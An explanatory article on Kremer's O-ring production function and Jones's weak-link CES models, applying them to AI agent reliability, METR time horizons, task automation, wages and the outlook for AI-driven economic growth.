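# The O-ring production function and weak-link limits to AI-driven growth

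## What do the O-ring and weak-link models say?

The O-ring production function is an economic formula for work in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product. Michael Kremer introduced it in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. Charles Jones took up the same question in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011), using the related idea of a weak link. A weak link is an essential task whose scarcity or poor quality limits total output, however good the other tasks become. Economists now use both models to think about artificial intelligence, which may make some tasks very cheap or very good while leaving others much as they were.

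The O-ring model is named after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a single joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the O-rings, doughnut-shaped rubber seals, failed to hold back hot gas. The cold that morning had made them brittle. The commission found no evidence that any of the shuttle's thousands of other components had contributed.

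### Kremer's production function

Kremer saw the same pattern in ordinary business. A company can fail through bad marketing even if its design, manufacturing and accounting are excellent, and a garment with a slight flaw sells at half price. His formula for expected output is:

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

The symbols have these meanings:

- E(y) is the expected output of one production process.
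- n is the number of tasks. For simplicity each task takes one worker.
- qᵢ is the quality of the work on task i, meaning the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, once the worker has done that task. It lies between 0 and 1.
- k is capital, and α is an exponent between 0 and 1 that makes each extra unit of capital add less than the one before.
- B is output per worker with one unit of capital when everybody performs perfectly.

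A quality of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%, or one who always reduces its value by 5%. Kremer also assumes that mistakes are independent, so one worker's mistake does not make another's more likely.

Because the qualities multiply, small flaws compound quickly. With ten tasks, a quality of 0.99 in each yields 90% of full value, 0.95 yields 60%, and 0.90 yields 35%. A process that needs ten people therefore loses about two thirds of its value even if each of them gets things right nine times in ten.

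In Kremer's model, a firm cannot replace one skilled worker with several less skilled ones within a single production process. Economists often assume it can, counting a worker who is half as good as half a worker, so that the firm can hire two instead. If a restaurant hires a second mediocre chef, it can serve a second mediocre dinner, but the first dinner gets no better. The same is true if a firm copies its whole process, which it can do as often as it likes.

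### Why good workers end up together

A good worker is worth most alongside other good workers. Suppose two firms need two workers each, and the four workers have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. A perfect product counts as 1. If the firms sort the workers by skill, they produce 0.81 and 0.25, a total of 1.06. If each firm takes one strong and one weak worker, each produces 0.45, a total of 0.90.

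Competition for staff produces this sorting. A firm that already has a 0.9 worker gains 0.36 by replacing a 0.5 partner with a 0.9 one. A firm that has a 0.5 worker gains only 0.20 from the same change, so it is outbid. Kremer's examples include Charlie Parker and Dizzy Gillespie, who played jazz together, and secretaries at investment banks, who earn more than those at retail banks.

The result depends on one worker being unable to make up for another's failure. Kremer himself gives the example of flying an airplane, where a second pilot can step in if the first one fails. If the same four workers fly two such planes in pairs, and each flight needs only one pilot to perform competently, sorting them by skill gives success rates of 0.99 and 0.75. Mixing them gives 0.95 on both flights, which is better in total. With a backup available, quantity can substitute for quality, and the best worker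 should be paired with the worst.

Where the O-ring function holds, wages rise steeply with skill. Kremer shows that they are proportional to worker quality, q, raised to the power n/(1−α). With ten tasks and α at one third, that power is 15, so a worker of quality 0.99 earns about 86% more than one of quality 0.95, though their work is only about 4% better. Part of the gap arises because better workers have better colleagues. The rest arises because firms give more equipment to people who are less likely to waste it.

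Kremer thought this could help explain the large income gaps between countries. Income per person in the United States was then about twenty times that of Bangladesh, after adjusting for prices. He cited a finding that in the early twentieth century one New England cotton worker did as much as nearly six Indian or Chinese workers using the same machines. Differences in ability that large are hard to believe, but under the O-ring function modest ones would be enough to produce these gaps. The function would also help explain why more capital does not flow to poor countries, and why rich countries specialise in complicated products such as aircraft, where more things can go wrong.

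Bottlenecks also reduce output indirectly. If the quality of two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, halves throughout an economy, output falls by 75%, and so does the reward for being better at any other task. People then have less reason to train for those other tasks, and quality drops further.

Kremer conceded that each of his facts might have other causes. Later evidence is mostly about the matching. In *O-Ring Production Networks*, Demir, Fieler and colleagues (2021) found that high-wage firms spend more on high-wage suppliers. When a rich country's demand for a firm's exports rose, wages rose at the firm and its suppliers, and the firm added workers and suppliers with higher wages than its existing ones. This is what we would expect if good inputs are worth more to firms that already have good inputs, but it does not show that the mechanism explains why whole countries are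 poor.

In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell similarly consider close complementarity a more likely main reason for wage sorting between firms than for income gaps between countries. Before rereading Kremer, they put the chance at 60 to 70% for wage sorting and, given the importance of institutions and natural resources, at 25 to 30% for income gaps. The rereading changed their views only a little. Fradkin also gives a counterexample from basketball, where the superstars are spread across teams instead of all playing for one.

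### Weak links and the CES function

Kremer's function has no setting for how easily a firm can make do with less of something. Jones added one. He measured activities such as electricity, transport and raw materials by their quantity, and combined them with a CES production function. The letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution". For two tasks of equal weight, in amounts x and z, output is:

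Y = [½ x^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, firms raise their relative use of it by about σ%. "Constant" means σ is the same at every mix of inputs.

The table holds the second task, z, at 1 and increases the first.

| σ | What output equals | x = 1 | x = 4 | x = 100 | x without limit |
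|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the smaller of the two amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | their harmonic mean | 1 | 1.6 | 1.98 | approaches 2 |
| 1 | their geometric mean | 1 | 2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | a mean that favours the larger amount | 1 | 2.25 | 30.25 | no ceiling |

At σ = 0, the Leontief case, extra x adds nothing to output. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra x raises output by less and less, and output never passes a fixed ceiling. The tasks are complements and both are essential, so the firm produces nothing if either is missing. At σ = 1 both are still essential, but output has no ceiling. Above 1, the firm can produce with only one of them. At σ = 2, for instance, it could drop x entirely and still produce a quarter of what it made at the start.

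In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) illustrate the ceiling by noting that if every task but one became infinite, total output would equal the amount of the remaining task. Their illustration leaves out the weights of one half, which changes only the units. With two tasks and σ at ½, output would start at 0.5 and approach 1, so it would still double at most.

The value of σ also determines how firms divide their spending between tasks. Suppose two tasks each take half of spending, and then the price of the first falls to a hundredth of its old level while the price of the second stays the same. With σ at ½, firms use ten times as much of the first task relative to the second. Since each unit costs a hundredth as much, relative spending on the first task falls to a tenth of what it was. Its cost share, meaning its fraction of total spending, drops from 50% to 9%, and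 the second task's share rises to 91%. At σ = 1 the shares would have stayed equal, and at σ = 2 the first task's share would have risen to 99%.

When σ is below 1, activities with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending as the others become cheaper. This is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. As a result, each further improvement to the fast task applies to a smaller part of the budget.

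### Multipliers and ways around a bottleneck

Jones combined weak links with a separate mechanism, the multiplier from intermediate goods. Intermediate goods are products, such as steel or electric power, that firms use up in making other products. If power generation becomes less productive, electricity costs more, and banks and builders produce less. That makes new hydroelectric dams harder to finance and build, which holds back power generation further.

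Let m be the share of intermediate goods in production. A 1% improvement in productivity everywhere raises output by 1% at first. The extra output supplies more inputs, which add another m per cent, then m² per cent, and so on, for a total multiplier of 1/(1−m). Jones found an average share of about 53% across 35 countries. He used one half, which makes the multiplier 2. Capital feeds back in the same way. With a capital share of one third, the combined multiplier is 3. Doubling productivity then raises output eightfold in the long run, compared with 2.8-fold without intermediate goods.

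Losses also compound. Jones imagines thieves taking half the steel from the steel plant, half the cars from the car plant, and half the pizzas from the delivery service. Because the cars are made with steel and the pizzas are delivered by car, some of the steel is in effect stolen three times.

He then tried the model on data from factories in the United States, China and India. In his baseline case, the rich country was 4.7 times as productive per worker as the poor one without intermediate goods, and 29 times with them. The actual ratios were lower than 29, at about 9 for China and 15 for India. Milder assumptions about how much productivity varies between plants gave ratios from about 8 to 17.

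Complementarity added much less. Lowering σ among intermediate goods from 1 to almost 0 raised the baseline amplification only from 5.5-fold to 6.8-fold, and it reduced the amplification in some of Jones's other cases. His results hardly depended on σ, which matters because he regarded it as poorly measured.

His explanation is that an economy can send extra resources to its weak links. For example, ten workers might make a product that needs one unit each of two tasks. Each worker can do four units a day of the first task or one unit of the second. With five workers on each, the second task limits output to five products a day. If three workers move to the second task, leaving two on the first, output rises to eight, although nobody has become better at either task. In Jones's model, too, even when σ is 0, such reallocation replaces the minimum of the productivities with their harmonic mean,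 which is higher.

Trade can also help if a country can import what it makes badly. A different way of doing the job can help too. Benzell says there are now two or three ways of getting into space, each perhaps with its own weak link, so no single weak link matters as much as the O-ring did for the shuttle.

These escapes are not always available. Taxes, theft or regulation may keep labour and capital from moving to where they are scarce, as they do in the poor countries Jones describes. Extra workers also do little to speed up a task that is slow for some reason other than a labour shortage.

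### How the two models differ

In the O-ring theory, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so output depends on all of them and not only on the lowest. People often describe the theory as though the worst component alone set the pace. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains it with a car in which some parts could probably stand 300 miles an hour, but the parts that could not limit its speed. Strictly, that is the CES function with σ at 0. Jones similarly reads Kremer as the extreme case without substitution. This is fair for quantities, since every product needs every task done once, but not for qualities.

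In Kremer's function, improving any task raises output, whereas in the car only improving the weakest part helps. With capital held fixed, perfecting a task of quality q multiplies output by 1/q, whatever the quality of the other tasks. Raising a task from 0.9 to perfect therefore adds 11% to output, and that task can add no more because quality cannot exceed 1. If all ten tasks start at 0.9 and nine of them become perfect, output rises from 35% to 90% of its full value, and the last flawed task accounts for the missing 10%.

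The CES form puts no such cap on a task, which can grow a hundredfold or a millionfold. When σ is below 1, the other tasks keep output finite. The lagging task also becomes more important as the others grow. In the two-task example with σ at ½, doubling z raises output by 33% when x is 1 and by 98% when x is 100. In Kremer's function, by contrast, perfecting the last flawed task raises output by the same percentage as perfecting the first.

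Which model fits AI therefore depends on what the AI changes. If it makes fewer mistakes in a task, Kremer's model is the natural choice. Gans and Goldfarb use it in *O-Ring Automation* to study how workers reallocate their time when machines take over part of a job. If AI makes a task so cheap that firms can have almost any amount of it, quantities matter, so Jones and Tonetti base their account of economic growth on the CES function.

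## How reliable must AI be, and what happens to the tasks left to people?

An AI agent is a program that works through a job step by step with little supervision. Kremer's function applies directly to an agent if every step must go right for the job to succeed. The quality of a step is p, the chance that the agent gets it right. If steps fail independently, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%.

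The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable once accuracy is high. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent can do about 69 steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to 50%. At 99.9%, it can do about 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, even though the agent can now manage tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

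### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI, has the best-known data on long tasks. It times skilled people on mostly software tasks, then works out the agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human time, at which the agent's success rate drops to 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that this time horizon was doubling about every seven months.

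*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) offers a simple explanation of how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate is then pⁿ, with n counting minutes instead of steps, and its 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

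The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for higher reliability. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, because three stretches at 80% each give a 51% chance of overall success. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Measured 80% horizons are generally less than a third of 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which is close enough to a third given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues reported that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 put the public frontier at about 12 hours for 50% and 1.5 hours for 80%, whereas a third would have been four hours. These estimates are rough, with ranges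 of 5 to 61 hours for the 50% horizon and 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes for the 80% horizon, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Still, the 50% horizons of individual models in Metavert's comparison were roughly four to ten times as long as their 80% horizons, so a third looks too optimistic.

METR finds very similar trends in time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, so the gap between them does not mean that reliability has stalled. If both horizons double every seven months, an eightfold gap means that the 80% horizon reaches any given length 21 months after the 50% horizon does.

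In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) had fitted the METR data with a Weibull curve, which allows the rate to change during a task, and found that it fell as the task went on for every model. With the typical shape parameter Hamilton found for AI agents, the 80% horizon would be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, which is near METR's recent figures. The data barely constrain the horizons for very high reliability, because the Weibull curve and the one METR uses fit about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty.

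The failure rate may instead fall because some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose half of all tasks carry a small, constant risk of failure per hour and the other half a large one. Agents soon fail the risky tasks, so the long tasks they complete are mostly low-risk, and the average failure rate falls with task length even though the rate within each task is constant. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot rule out this explanation, or even a failure rate that rises within each task.

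Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the failure rate changes as a task goes on. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. Zhao found no model for which the repeated runs showed a falling rate. For the five leading models in METR's older dataset, two successes were more common than they would be if the rate were constant or falling. In the newer dataset, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Even in the older dataset, errors may build up within a task, or longer tasks may be harder per minute.

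METR found that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its reliability varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying may well work for the mixed third but is useless for the tasks it always fails, and somebody has to find out which tasks those are.

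### Catching errors

The formula pⁿ assumes that any error ruins the whole task, but people and machines can check their work. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without error. Adding a check that catches nine in ten errors and prompts a retry raises the success rate per step to about 99.9%, because a tenth of the original errors slip through and the retry occasionally fails. The chance of completing all 100 steps rises to about 90%, so even a mediocre check improves reliability about as much as a tenfold cut in the agent's own error rate.

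How early the check happens also matters. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

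The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. One mistake made the next more likely, so failures were not independent. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering did not. These reasoning models could also do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed over 2,100, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

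In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used error correction to solve a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that got each move right 99.9% of the time would make about a thousand mistakes.

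Their system gave each move to a separate agent, so no agent had to work from a long record that might contain errors. It then sampled several answers for each move, counted each as a vote, and accepted the first answer to lead by three votes. If each vote is right 99% of the time and the votes are independent, a wrong answer wins only about once in a million moves. The system finished the puzzle without an error. Three votes were enough for the vast majority of moves. A few took notably more, which suggests that the agents tended to make the same mistake on those moves, and voting cannot fix a mistake that most of the agents share.

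Both experiments used steps with a short, unambiguous right answer, which much valuable work lacks. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out relevant information. METR found that performance dropped substantially when it scored the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Automatic tests can also pass bad work. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on METR's tasks longer than eight hours. Retrying is possible only if the first failure did no lasting damage, and the failure of the Challenger's seals destroyed the shuttle.

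How reliable an AI must be therefore depends on how hard its work is to check. An AI that gets 99% of steps right can be reliable enough if an easy test catches most of its errors. But when only an expert can tell good work from bad, checking becomes one of the tasks left to people.

### The focus effect

Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* is about the tasks left to people. The focus effect is the gain in quality when a worker spends the time freed by automation on the remaining tasks. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the model step by step.

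A worker has h hours and divides them equally between n tasks. The quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a, so it equals ah/n. As in Kremer's function, the qualities multiply, and output is:

(ah/n)ⁿ

Machines of quality θ now take over k of the tasks. The worker has h/(n−k) hours for each of the others, and output becomes:

θᵏ × (ah/(n−k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Output rises if the second expression is larger than the first. Rearranging gives the condition:

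θ > (ah/n) × ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k)

The first term on the right is the worker's old quality. The second is less than 1 as long as at least one task remains, so output can rise even if the machine is worse than the worker was. The table gives results for a job with ten tasks.

| Tasks automated | Time for each remaining task | Machine quality needed to break even, relative to the worker's old quality | Output if the machines match the worker's old quality |
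|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times as much | 39% | 2.6 times as high |
| 5 | twice as much | 50% | 32 times as high |
| 9 | ten times as much | 77% | 10 times as high |
| 10 | no tasks remain | 100% | unchanged |

If machines half as good as the worker take over five of the ten tasks, output stays the same, because the worker then does the other five twice as well. These figures leave out the cost of renting the machines.

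They also depend on the generous assumption that doubling the time spent on a task always doubles its quality, with no upper limit. In Kremer's version quality cannot exceed 1. If the worker already performs each task at 0.9, extra time can raise the five remaining tasks only to 1. The machine then needs a quality of 0.81 to break even, which is 90% of the worker's level instead of half. A machine that matches the worker raises output by at most 69%, instead of 32-fold. We should therefore expect a large focus effect mainly where people do their work badly for lack of time.

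The model also implies that firms may automate tasks in bundles. If each machine in the earlier ten-task example matches the worker and costs four times the value of the job's original output, automating one task loses money because it adds only 1.6 times that output. Five machines add 31 times the original output and cost 20 times its value. A firm that considers one task at a time would therefore never start, even though automating several at once would be profitable. Machines can thus improve or get cheaper gradually for years with little visible effect, until many firms automate at about the same time.

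Other models reach similar conclusions through different mechanisms. In *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks adds little, because workers keep doing some of them for practice. Automating the rest adds more. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the key factor is the order of tasks in the workflow.

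### Why exposure scores can mislead

Economists often estimate AI's effect on an occupation from the share of its tasks that AI could help with. In the most cited study, as Imas recounts, Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as directly exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. They estimated that around 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and that about 19% could see at least half affected.

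Eloundou and colleagues claimed only to measure where AI could be involved, but readers often take such a score as the share of the job that will disappear. Gans and Goldfarb argue that this reading overstates displacement when tasks are complements. If AI takes over five of ten tasks, the firm still needs somebody for the other five, and that person's work may now be worth more, so pay can rise.

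The type of task automated matters as well as the number. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes an analysis by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. They separated automation that raises the expertise a job requires from automation that lowers it, which an ordinary exposure score would treat alike. Only automation that lowers the required expertise predicted stagnating wages and job losses.

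### Evidence from checkouts and hospitals

The most direct test of the focus effect comes from supermarkets. *Automation Enables Specialization* (Gong and Png, 2023) uses data on 38 cashiers and about 152,000 transactions at four Singapore stores, where managers rotated cashiers daily between two kinds of counter. At conventional counters, cashiers scanned and packed the goods and took payment. At the others, they only scanned and packed, and customers paid at a machine.

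Cashiers scanned 10.9% faster when they did not have to take payment (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 17%), and the slower cashiers gained most. The researchers calculate that the productivity gain from faster scanning was more than 60% as large as the gain from the time saved on payments. At the conventional counters, cashiers who scanned 1% faster took about 0.66% longer to collect payment, which suggests that each task made the other more tiring.

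The experiment supports the idea that losing one task makes people better at the rest, but it does not test the O-ring formula. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the worker spends more time on each remaining task, whereas the cashiers spent less. Gong and Png measured speed but not quality, and they could not fully rule out that customers behaved differently at the two counters. The cashiers' gain of a tenth is also far smaller than the gains in the model's examples.

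Radiologists are the usual example from AI. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and has more time for difficult diagnoses. Imas counts over 870 radiology tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and argues that they help radiologists without replacing them. This fits the focus effect but is weak evidence for it, because the number of approved tools doesn't measure how radiologists use the time they save or whether their diagnoses have improved. Hospitals may also reorganize the job. Gans suggests that one hospital might combine consulting other doctors and supervising the AI in a single role, while another might split them between two specialists. The radiologists who gain would not necessarily be the ones who are good at reading images.

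### When the focus effect does not protect workers

When each worker produces more, a firm may need fewer workers. Suppose each worker becomes twice as productive and the price of the product halves. The effect on employment depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. If the elasticity is 2, customers buy four times as much, and the firm needs twice as many workers. If it is ½, they buy only 41% more, and the firm needs 29% fewer workers. Workers who keep their jobs may earn more while others lose theirs.

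Jobs with few tasks are at greater risk. Imas gives the example of long-haul truck drivers, whose main task is to drive safely while others often do the loading and logistics. A truck driver may have a lower exposure score than a management consultant but be much easier to replace once trucks can drive themselves.

The number of tasks also affects how hard firms try to automate them. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one task must keep paying the worker if 19 others remain, but saves the whole wage if that task was the only one left. The last task is therefore the most rewarding to automate, and it is also the point at which the worker's time is most concentrated and perhaps best paid. Once a machine takes over that task, the effect of concentrating the worker's time disappears. In the last row of the table, ten machines that match the worker produce the same amount as the worker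 did alone.

### Wages when computing power can do all essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens to pay after that point. The model's two main assumptions are that computers can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, given enough computing power (compute), and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. For the economy to keep growing, bottleneck work must either keep increasing in amount or rise in value without limit. The category is somewhat broader than weak links, and Restrepo's possible examples include energy production and science. Supplementary work, perhaps live performance or hospitality, can stay fixed in amount without becoming ever more valuable.

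The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would hold everything else back. Some supplementary work may stay with people. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human work, and A is the output per unit of compute. People and computers now add to each other's output instead of multiplying it.

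A worker then earns the value of the compute needed to replace them. Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to do an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit could produce $3 worth of output elsewhere. The accountant earns $30 an hour, however large the economy becomes. The same calculation caps wages for supplementary work that people keep, since firms would automate it if wages went any higher. Because wages are capped while Q grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

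What happens to wages when a skill's last task is automated depends on what was holding automation back. If compute is scarce, firms automate the task only when its wage has reached the cost of the compute, so the wage does not fall suddenly. If compute is plentiful but no algorithm can do the task yet, people who can do it earn a premium because they are scarce, and they lose that premium as soon as an algorithm becomes available. The second case should worry workers who are benefiting from the focus effect.

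Restrepo nevertheless shows that total wages would be at least as high as before such AI existed. If they were lower, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn their old wages. The result covers total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone had to compete with the AI economy for land and energy, its workers might no longer be able to afford what they need to produce as before.

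## How much could weak links slow AI-driven growth?

Restrepo describes where the economy ends up once machines can do all the work that growth depends on. Getting there may take a long time. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor computers changed that rate for long. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) discusses two readings of this history. AI may raise growth because it can automate the search for new ideas, or it may be the latest in a line of great inventions that the economy needs just to keep growing at 2%.

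### How automation can leave growth steady

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (working paper 2017, final version 2019), treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. In their model, σ is below 1, people can do any task, and machines can do only some. Automating a task means moving it from labour to capital.

A small example shows the effect on growth. Suppose σ is ½, and a machine does as much as a worker at any task it can do. At first there is one machine per worker, and machines can do half the tasks. The number of machines then grows ninefold.

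| | Tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | half | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| More machines, no new automation | half | 9 | 1.8 | 10% |
| More machines and more automation | three quarters | 9 | 4 | 50% |

The second row shows Baumol's cost disease. The automated tasks make up a shrinking share of costs, and output can never reach twice its starting level. In the third row, machines take over half of the tasks that people still did. Each remaining human task then gets twice as many workers, and the newly automated tasks restore capital's share of income.

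The economy can repeat this step indefinitely. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, growth in output per person settles at x/(1−σ). With σ at ½ and x at 1%, that is 2% a year. The share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and capital's share of income stays stable. Continuous automation is therefore compatible with the steady growth of the twentieth century.

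If machines can do every task, output is proportional to capital, and no human task holds it back. Suppose the economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and starts with capital worth 2.5 years of output. It then grows 3% a year. If new ideas double the output of each machine, growth rises to 11%, and if they double it again, to 27%. When machines also produce the ideas, growth allows more research, which raises growth further. Growth can then become explosive in the formal sense, meaning that output approaches infinity in finite time.

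Aghion and colleagues accept that possibility, but their main theme is that growth may depend less on what the economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

### What infinitely productive tasks would add

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. Let s be the cost share of those tasks. The CES formula is a sum with one term for each group of tasks:

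Y^((σ−1)/σ) = (term for the improved tasks) + (term for the other tasks)

Under competition, each group's cost share equals its term's share of the sum. The improved tasks therefore start with a fraction s of the total and the others with 1−s. Because σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, and the first term shrinks to zero as the amount of those tasks goes to infinity. That leaves:

Y_new^((σ−1)/σ) = (1−s) × Y_old^((σ−1)/σ)

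Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the gain:

Y_new / Y_old = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. With σ at ½, infinitely productive software would raise output by 2%. For their second case, Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all labour income, or a third of GDP, goes to cognitive work that a remote worker could do with a computer. With σ at 0.3, making all of that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by 19%. (They print 18%, apparently a rounding slip.)

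The table gives the factor by which output rises for other values of σ.

| Cost share of the improved tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones's article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* also gives a gain of 19%, but Conversable Economist reports that this gain comes from replacing half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% in that case only if σ is 0.2. If σ is 0.3, the gain is 35%.

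These gains are small partly because the formula holds the other tasks fixed. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could move to the remaining human tasks. Suppose they were as good at those tasks as the people already doing them, so that labour there doubled. With σ at 0.3, GDP would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Many of them would be worse at the new work, so the true figure is probably below 48%, but 19% is too low for an economy that has had time to adjust.

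### How much past growth came from automation?

To connect the model to history, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when. For each industry, the tool listed essential tasks that people did in 1950 and that the industry still needs, such as fitting windshields in car making. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in different years. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the automated share of tasks in US private business rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

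Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official data on output, wages and capital. They assumed that σ is 0.3 and that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average human task. On these assumptions, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Moving a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same, but it brings gains later as the machine keeps improving.

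They then estimated what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Capital would have lost most of its share of income, as in the second row of the example with nine machines per worker. By 2023 its share would have been almost zero, compared with the actual 42%. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of capital and labour combined, would not have happened.

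This estimate falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that TFP had fallen since 1950. It depends even more on the automation rate. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. In the January version, they called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results. A language model has little evidence for estimating how automated a task was in 1957, so an error of that size is plausible. The 87% is therefore a rough estimate, even though Jones and Tonetti present it as a lower bound.

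### Two simulations

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output pays for new ideas, which improve machines much faster than they improve people. Better machines then take over more tasks in both production and research, which leads to more ideas. They assume that people get only 0.5% better at their own tasks each year, a figure they say they chose by introspection to fit the low values in their data.

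In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the long run:

- Machines eventually do every task, and growth explodes.
- People always keep 3% of tasks, and growth falls back to the slow rate at which people improve.
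- The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

The three paths look the same for about 75 years. Someone could therefore correctly predict that growth will eventually explode and still see almost nothing unusual in their lifetime.

In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer sector, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect a mixture of the two.

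As the human share shrinks towards zero, whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback between growth and ideas. Jones and Tonetti summarise this strength in one number, and growth explodes if it is above 1. The number is 0.95 in their first simulation, where growth would rise very slowly to 19% a year, and 2.06 in their second. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, the first simulation is much better evidence for slow growth in the coming decades than against an explosion later.

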